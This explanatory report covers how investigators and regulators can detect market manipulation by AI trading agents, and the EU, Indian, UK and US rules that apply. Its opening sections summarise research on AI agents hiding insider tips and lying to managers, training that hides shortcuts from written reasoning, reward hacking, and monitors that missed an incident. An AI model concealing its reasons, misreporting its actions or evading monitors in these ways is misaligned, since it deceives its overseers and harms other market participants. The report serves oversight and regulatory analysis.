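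Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two newer models in the same setting and varied only whether Amy already knew about the tip. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6. So concealment depended partly on whether it could mislead her. However, the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive framing and 8 with negative framing.

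Shkolnikov also looked at where the strategy came from. Some prompts gave the models a goal of preserving the gains and included a statement that disclosure would forfeit them. Others added an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. An investigator should read the agent's full instructions before attributing a strategy to the agent, since a tactic written by someone at the firm is evidence about that person.

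An agent's later explanations are the least reliable evidence of its purpose. Shkolnikov asked models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no run could yet contain a choice that differed from the others. When asked later, the models still named options from across the list, and their explanations fitted whichever one they had named. A trading agent could likewise explain a purchase with a reason that played no part in its decision to buy.

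Reasoning from before the trade is more useful. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B traded on the same kind of tip. It wrote in its private reasoning that it could not mention the tip "to maintain plausible deniability" and should attribute the trade to additional analysis. When the manager asked, it replied that "we were just lucky". The investigator should believe the plan over the later explanation that contradicts it.

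An innocent plan proves less, partly because training can affect what a model writes about its reasoning. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

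A trading firm could cause the same problem by penalising its agent whenever the agent mentioned moving the settlement price in its reasoning. The agent might stop mentioning the price but keep buying before the close. Anyone who cites an agent's clean reasoning as a defence should have to show that nobody trained the agent to produce it.

Anthropic's investigation gives a reason not to take even spontaneous reasoning literally. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic treated this as what the model believed. By September the company regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said the systems were real for only 1% of its actions.

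Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that it reveals misbehaviour better than watching actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommends the method but warns that it may be fragile. The method now shows signs of becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

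### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For a trading agent, they might show whether it was processing information about its futures position when it chose the size of a share purchase, even if it mentioned only the shares in its written reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One model describes the activations in ordinary words, another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method found cases where a Claude model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the descriptions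 sometimes contain made-up details.

Anthropic applied the tool to the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. In 44 of them, or 19%, the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic called this only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. In another analysis, the tool described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument for continuing in those answers, so the description may have only summarized the text.

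A simpler tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success. Training a probe for market manipulation would require reliable examples of manipulative and innocent trades. If all the manipulative examples took place just before the close, the probe might end up detecting late trading instead.

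As of December 2026, these tools could at most provide a lead in a trading case or support a conclusion that other evidence had already suggested. Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses them in working monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar point about new monitoring techniques in general, whose limits researchers understand poorly. A firm that rents a model usually can't see its activations, so an investigator would also need help from the company that built it.

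### Why most alarms are false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 trading episodes are manipulative, and that a test catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 95 manipulative episodes and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged episodes are manipulative.

A second, independent test of equal quality helps a great deal. It flags about 90 of the 95 manipulative episodes and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones, so about 47% of the episodes that both tests flag are manipulative. The same result follows from multiplying odds. The odds of manipulation start at 1 to 9,999, and each test multiplies them by 0.95/0.01, or 95:

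(1/9,999) × 95 × 95 ≈ 0.90.

Odds of 0.90 to 1 equal a probability of about 47%. Together, the two tests also miss about 10 of the 100 real cases.

In practice, tests are rarely independent, because one innocent cause can set off several of them. A bank that has to hedge quickly before the close will trade late, pay more than necessary and move the price, so tests for timing, cost and price impact will all flag its trading. If the second test flags 30% of the innocent episodes that the first one flagged, instead of 1%, then 30 times as many innocent episodes will fail both tests.

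| Tests | Manipulative episodes flagged | Innocent episodes flagged | Share that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent tests | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two tests that share many false alarms | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |

Repeated alarms about the same agent aren't independent evidence, since a harmless quirk in its policy may set off the same test every day. A second check can also be unreliable if it reads text the agent wrote. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

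The best second test uses different information from the first. If an exchange flags the timing of some orders, the firm's exposure records will usually add more than another statistic from the order book. Narrowing the search also helps. Suppose half the manipulative episodes are among the 5,000 episodes in which a trader with a large derivatives position buys just before an expiry. In that group, the original test would flag about 48 manipulative episodes and 50 innocent ones, so nearly half its alarms would be real. However, the narrower search would miss the other 50 manipulative episodes outside the group.

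Anthropic's search for incidents shows how large this problem can become. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others as serious.

### From suspicion to a finding of intent

An inquiry needs only enough evidence to justify asking the firm for its records, and a false alarm at that stage takes up some of the firm's time. A finding of intent can lead to fines, a trading ban or prison, so it needs evidence that innocent trading would be unlikely to produce. The table ranks the evidence by how well it supports a finding of intent, strongest first.

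| Evidence | Does it justify an inquiry? | Does it support a finding of intent? |
|---|---|---|
| A person's message, or a rule someone wrote, that treats moving the price as a gain | Yes | Strongly, against the people who wrote or approved it |
| Trades that stop in a counterfactual test once they can't affect the payout | Yes, though investigators usually need an inquiry to run the test | Strongly for the agent's purpose, but not for the firm's |
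| Trades that grow with the second position over many days | Yes | Moderately, if forecasts and other needs don't explain them |
| A plan to move the price in the agent's reasoning before the trade | Yes | Moderately for the agent's purpose |
| Persistence after a specific warning | Yes | Moderately for the firm's intent, and hardly at all for the agent's purpose |
| Costly timing or order types when cheaper ones were available | Yes | Weakly |
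| A position larger than the documented exposure | Yes | Weakly |
| Net exposure that gains from the price move | Only alongside unusual trading | Weakly |
| Signals from interpretability tools | Only as a lead | Weakly |
| The agent's explanation after the trade | Only if it conflicts with the records | Hardly at all |

Some tests that give only weak evidence of guilt can give good evidence of innocence. If an agent's firm would lose from the price move, the agent probably wasn't trying to cause it, provided that the investigator has found all the firm's positions. If the agent keeps buying in the counterfactual test, that is weaker evidence of innocence, because a trained policy may not respond to unfamiliar changes, as happened with the CoinRun agent.

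In the fund's case, a costly purchase just before the close, together with futures on 2 million shares, would be enough to open an inquiry. If the purchases also grew with the futures position over a year, and nearly disappeared when the agent was re-run with the settlement price set at noon, an investigator could reasonably conclude that the agent was buying to raise the settlement price. To conclude that the fund's managers intended this too, the investigator would need evidence of what they knew, such as test results they had read or an exchange's warning they had ignored.

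## Rules that do not depend on proving intent

A regulator may be able to act even if an investigator can't show what the fund's managers knew. Some laws forbid certain effects on prices, whatever the trader intended. Others cap the size of positions or require firms to test and control their software. These rules avoid the problem of finding intent in a program, but they can also apply to a bank that only wants to hedge.

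### The EU's ban on misleading effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since July 2016. Under Article 12, a trade, an order or "any other behaviour" is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It is also manipulation if it secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to. Neither part mentions intent. (Spreading false information is different, because it counts only if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false.)

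An annex lists indicators that regulators and exchanges must consider, including:

- orders that make up a large share of the day's trading and move the price
- orders from someone with a large position that move the price
- a burst of trading that moves the price, followed by a reversal
- orders that change the best bid or offer and disappear before anyone accepts them
- trading that moves a settlement or reference price around the time of its calculation.

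None of these indicators proves manipulation by itself. The fund's purchase before the close could match all of them except the disappearing orders, but the bank's identical purchase would match most of them too.

A trader has a defence if it can establish both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed an accepted market practice. The second condition is difficult to meet because national regulators have to approve such practices in advance, and the few they have approved mostly cover contracts in which a broker keeps a company's shares liquid. Share buybacks and price stabilisation have their own exemptions, but hedging has no general one. The bank could therefore prove that it needed every share and still not qualify for the defence.

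The bank's better argument is that its purchase was real demand, so the signal wasn't false and the price wasn't artificial. Norway's Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it acquitted the two traders who had exploited Timber Hill's program, although Norwegian law already followed the EU's earlier directive on market abuse. The bank could not rely on the price move being brief, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2011 case between the trading firm IMC and the Dutch regulator that a price can be artificial even if it doesn't last.

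| | EU Market Abuse Regulation | CFTC's four-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the price | A likely false signal or abnormal price is enough | The CFTC must prove an artificial price, except for an attempt |
| State of mind | Not part of the basic ban | The CFTC must prove specific intent |
| Reasons for the trade | The trader must establish the defence | The trader has no legal duty to establish a reason |

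The EU approach makes the fund easier to punish, but the regulator would still have to show that the purchase made the price misleading or abnormal. That requires a good estimate of what the price would have been without the purchase, which SEBI struggled to produce in the Jane Street case.

### India's caps on index options

A regulator can cap positions without estimating price impact. After its interim order against Jane Street, SEBI limited each firm's net position in index options to the equivalent of ₹50 billion of the index during the day and ₹15 billion at the end of the day, according to Global Trading's *SEBI caps positions at a tenth of Jane Street’s trades* (2025). A separate ₹100 billion limit on gross positions stops a firm from building huge positions in opposite directions that cancel out.

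Jane Street's bearish options position peaked at ₹466 billion on January 17, 2024, more than nine times the present intraday limit.

A cap reduces the incentive to manipulate by more than it reduces the position. In the earlier model of a trader who buys units before settlement, the highest possible profit is λQ²/2, where Q is the trader's exposure and λ is the price impact of each unit. Reducing the exposure from 5,000 units to 500 would cut this profit from $12,500 to $125. An agent trained under the cap would therefore have much less to gain from discovering the strategy.

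Exchanges monitor the intraday limits with at least four random snapshots, one of them between 2:45 and 3:30 p.m. Suppose a firm exceeds the limit for one hour in the morning, and the other three snapshots fall at independent random times between 9:15 a.m. and 2:45 p.m. The chance that all three miss the breach is

(270/330)³ ≈ 55%.

If the firm did the same on five expiry days, the chance of at least one snapshot catching it would be about 95%. Random timing also stops an agent from learning when to reduce its position, though an agent that loses reward for each breach might learn to keep them short.

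The cap can also restrict honest traders. In the first eight minutes of trading on January 17, Jane Street sold the equivalent of ₹87.5 billion of the index through options, and arbitrage is a fairly good explanation of those trades. Under the present limit, the firm would have had to stop at ₹50 billion, and the gap between option and share prices might have lasted longer.

A dealer that hedged its options with shares could also breach the options limit with zero net exposure, if the exchange did not offset the shares against the options. SEBI tried to accommodate firms that quote prices to other traders. Global Trading reports that an earlier proposal would have set the end-of-day net limit at only ₹5 billion.

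These limits do not cover every way to manipulate a market. They apply only to index options. Trading members' index futures have a separate limit, the higher of ₹75 billion or 15% of outstanding contracts. A firm can also move to smaller stocks, where a modest position may be enough to move the price. And because the limits apply to each firm separately, ten firms using similar agents could together hold ten times as much as one firm may.

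### Testing, kill switches and records

European firms that trade with algorithms also have duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The main ones come from MiFID II and a detailed standard called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. A firm that wants to use a new trading algorithm has to do roughly the following:

1. Test it away from the live market, to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading.
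2. Have a person designated by senior management approve it.
3. Introduce it cautiously, with limits on its orders, positions and markets.
4. Block orders whose price or size is outside set limits, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
5. Keep a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders.
6. Run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation.
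7. Review the whole system every year, including how it copes with twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months.

High-frequency firms must also keep time-stamped records of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years. A commodity merchant that trades by algorithm as a member of an exchange generally has the main MiFID II duties too, even if it isn't a licensed investment firm.

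Regulators can punish a breach of such duties without showing that anyone wanted to move a price. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest. In 2024 UK regulators, applying rules similar to the EU's, fined the bank a total of £61.6 million for weak controls.

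These controls are better at stopping obvious errors than at stopping a learned strategy. The fund's agent would pass a stress test, and its purchases would probably pass a price limit because they were at most 0.8% above the starting price. The surveillance might flag them, but a system that monitors only the shares would miss the reason for buying. The pre-launch test would be more useful if the firm included its futures in the simulation.

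Learning agents also make it harder to decide when a firm has to test again. A firm must repeat its tests after a substantial update, but an agent that keeps training can change its behaviour without anyone rewriting its code. The AFM warned in April 2026 that later training may weaken a safeguard that worked at launch. It suggested that firms record each model version, retraining, change of objective and human intervention, and that regulators monitor what agents do in live trading instead of relying on the constraints built into them. The AFM offered these suggestions for debate, and they create no new legal duties.

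A kill switch can hurt a hedger by leaving its hedge unfinished. Suppose the bank needs 200,000 shares and an alert stops its agent after 80,000. If the price then rises by $2 before a person can restart the agent, the bank loses about $240,000 on the 120,000 shares it didn't buy. A firm therefore needs a manual way to finish a hedge, or at least a rule that distinguishes orders reducing its exposure from orders increasing it.

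### Regulation AT and what replaced it

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed similar duties for US futures in Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The rule would have required some automated trading firms to register, test their systems, use risk controls and keep their source code for inspection.

The source code requirement drew the most opposition. Under the first version, the CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected a firm's code without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets and that the government might fail to protect it. A revised proposal in 2016 required either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners, but this did not satisfy critics.

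The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Each exchange has considerable freedom in how it meets these requirements.

This approach costs firms less and lets exchanges adapt their controls to their own markets. But it can miss an agent that buys a little too much before each settlement, because that doesn't disrupt the market. The principles also don't require firms to test for manipulation or keep the records an investigator would need to re-run the agent.

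Access to source code would be less useful now than it seemed in 2015, because the code around a learned policy reveals little about its strategy. The testing records might have been the more valuable part of Regulation AT.

US law has one broad duty that doesn't depend on intent. Firms registered with the CFTC must diligently supervise how their employees and agents handle accounts. In January 2017, Citigroup paid $25 million to settle findings that its traders had spoofed Treasury futures and that it had failed to supervise them. A fund that trades only its own money may not have to register, so this duty may not cover every firm that uses a trading agent.

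### Making the firm pay for harm

The law could also make firms compensate people harmed by their AI agents. Under a negligence rule, which is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of manipulating a price and costing other traders $5 million. A test costing $200,000 a year would reduce that chance to 2%. The test would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year, so a reasonable firm would run it.

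| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence: expected compensation | $500,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability: expected compensation | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the test | $0 | $200,000 |

Negligence and strict liability both give the firm a reason to test its agent. Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable precautions isn't liable, but a court has to know which precautions were reasonable, and few are well established for trading agents. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to look for better precautions that courts don't yet know about. It also removes most of the benefit of not testing, since a firm that never tests its agent is still liable for the harm it causes.

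However, strict liability still requires a definition of the harm. If a firm had to compensate everyone who traded at a price its agent had moved, the bank would pay each time it hedged. If the firm had to pay only for manipulation, a court would again need to distinguish the bank's hedging from the fund's manipulation.

EU liability law does not fill this gap. A new directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026, but it does not cover purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

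### Where supervisors stood in late 2026

Supervisors said a lot about trading agents in 2026, but few of their statements changed firms' duties. European officials mostly applied existing rules to these agents. The AFM noted that ESMA holds regulated firms fully responsible for meeting MiFID II, however complex their AI becomes. The AFM likewise considered firms fully responsible for their self-learning models. ESMA's February briefing on algorithmic trading is guidance for national supervisors, so it adds no legal duties.

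The AFM study proposes that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company answerable for it. An agent created by another agent would have the same regulatory status as its parent. If the fund's agent set up a second program to buy the shares, the fund could not treat that program as somebody else's. The proposal would help a regulator determine whom to question, but not whether the purchase was manipulative.

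The AFM also proposed closer scrutiny for opaque systems and more predictable treatment for well-governed ones. That would reward firms for keeping the evidence an investigator needs. The risk is that a firm could have tidy documents and still run an agent that has learned to avoid alerts. The AFM warns that complex algorithms may vary their timing or spread their orders across markets in ways that make patterns harder to detect.

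The Bank of England was more concerned with many agents reacting at once. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, deputy governor Breeden (2026) argued that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank was using simulations to study which features of agents cause them to trade alike. Breeden also raised the possibility of a switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. Such a switch would interrupt every hedger in that market, including those whose own systems were working.

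Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if their AI went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). He gave a speech on AI agents, "Principals and Agents", on November 11, 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he said that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The committee's November assessment also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Neither the speech nor the assessment is a rule for trading firms.

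The CFTC was at an earlier stage. In September, it announced a series of public forums, starting with one on AI and "agentic finance" (CFTC, 2026). At that forum, on October 28, CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked whether developers of trading agents should have to register, who is responsible for what an agent does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He did not propose a rule.

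The question about customers matters for position limits as well as for blame, because the CFTC can't add up several agents' positions if it can't tell that one person controls them. Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike, and that their speed could make surveillance harder. But EconoTimes reports that Selig thought agents might also help hedgers by giving smaller businesses risk-management tools that only large institutions have now. Expensive testing requirements could make those tools unaffordable for smaller businesses.

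The CFTC, which supervises these markets, lost about a fifth of its staff between late 2024 and late 2025. In August 2025 it adopted surveillance software from the exchange operator Nasdaq. The software produces automated alerts and compares trading across markets, which can help a small agency find suspicious trades, but people still have to obtain a firm's records and work out which alerts are false.

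### The cost to hedgers and the gap in intent rules

Critics of effect-based rules reasonably worry that the rules would reduce liquidity. A bank that sells an option has to hedge it, sometimes quickly and in a thin market. If each hedge carries a 1% risk of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $10,000. For the bank's options on 400,000 shares, that is 2.5 cents a share, which the bank would probably add to the price. It might also refuse to sell options when markets are volatile and customers need them most.

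Yet a rule based only on intent would let the fund keep the $760,000 it made if nobody there had planned or understood the strategy. The traders on the other side of the futures lose just as much whether the purchase resulted from a person's decision or from a training process.

The EU has had an effect-based ban on manipulation for about two decades, and banks there still sell options and hedge them. This is some evidence that hedging can continue under such a ban. But that may be because regulators seldom use the ban against ordinary hedges, which does little to reassure a bank deciding whether to make an unusually large one.

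Regulators could reduce the conflict by varying the penalty with the evidence. A regulator that could show only an effect on the price might take back the trader's net gain from that effect. The bank lost about $40,000 to its own price impact, so it would repay nothing, while the fund would repay $760,000. The manufacturer that gained $500 from buying its supplies before settlement would repay $500, which is tolerable even if the timing was an innocent coincidence. EU regulators can already take away profits from market abuse where they can determine the amount, though they can also impose much larger fines.

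Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, however. If regulators caught the fund one time in ten, it would keep the profit from the other nine. The penalty would have to be about ten times the gain to make the strategy unprofitable, which would be unfair to the manufacturer. A penalty that large would be easier to justify against a firm that had skipped the required tests, failed to keep its agent's records or ignored a warning, because a careful hedger can avoid all three failures.
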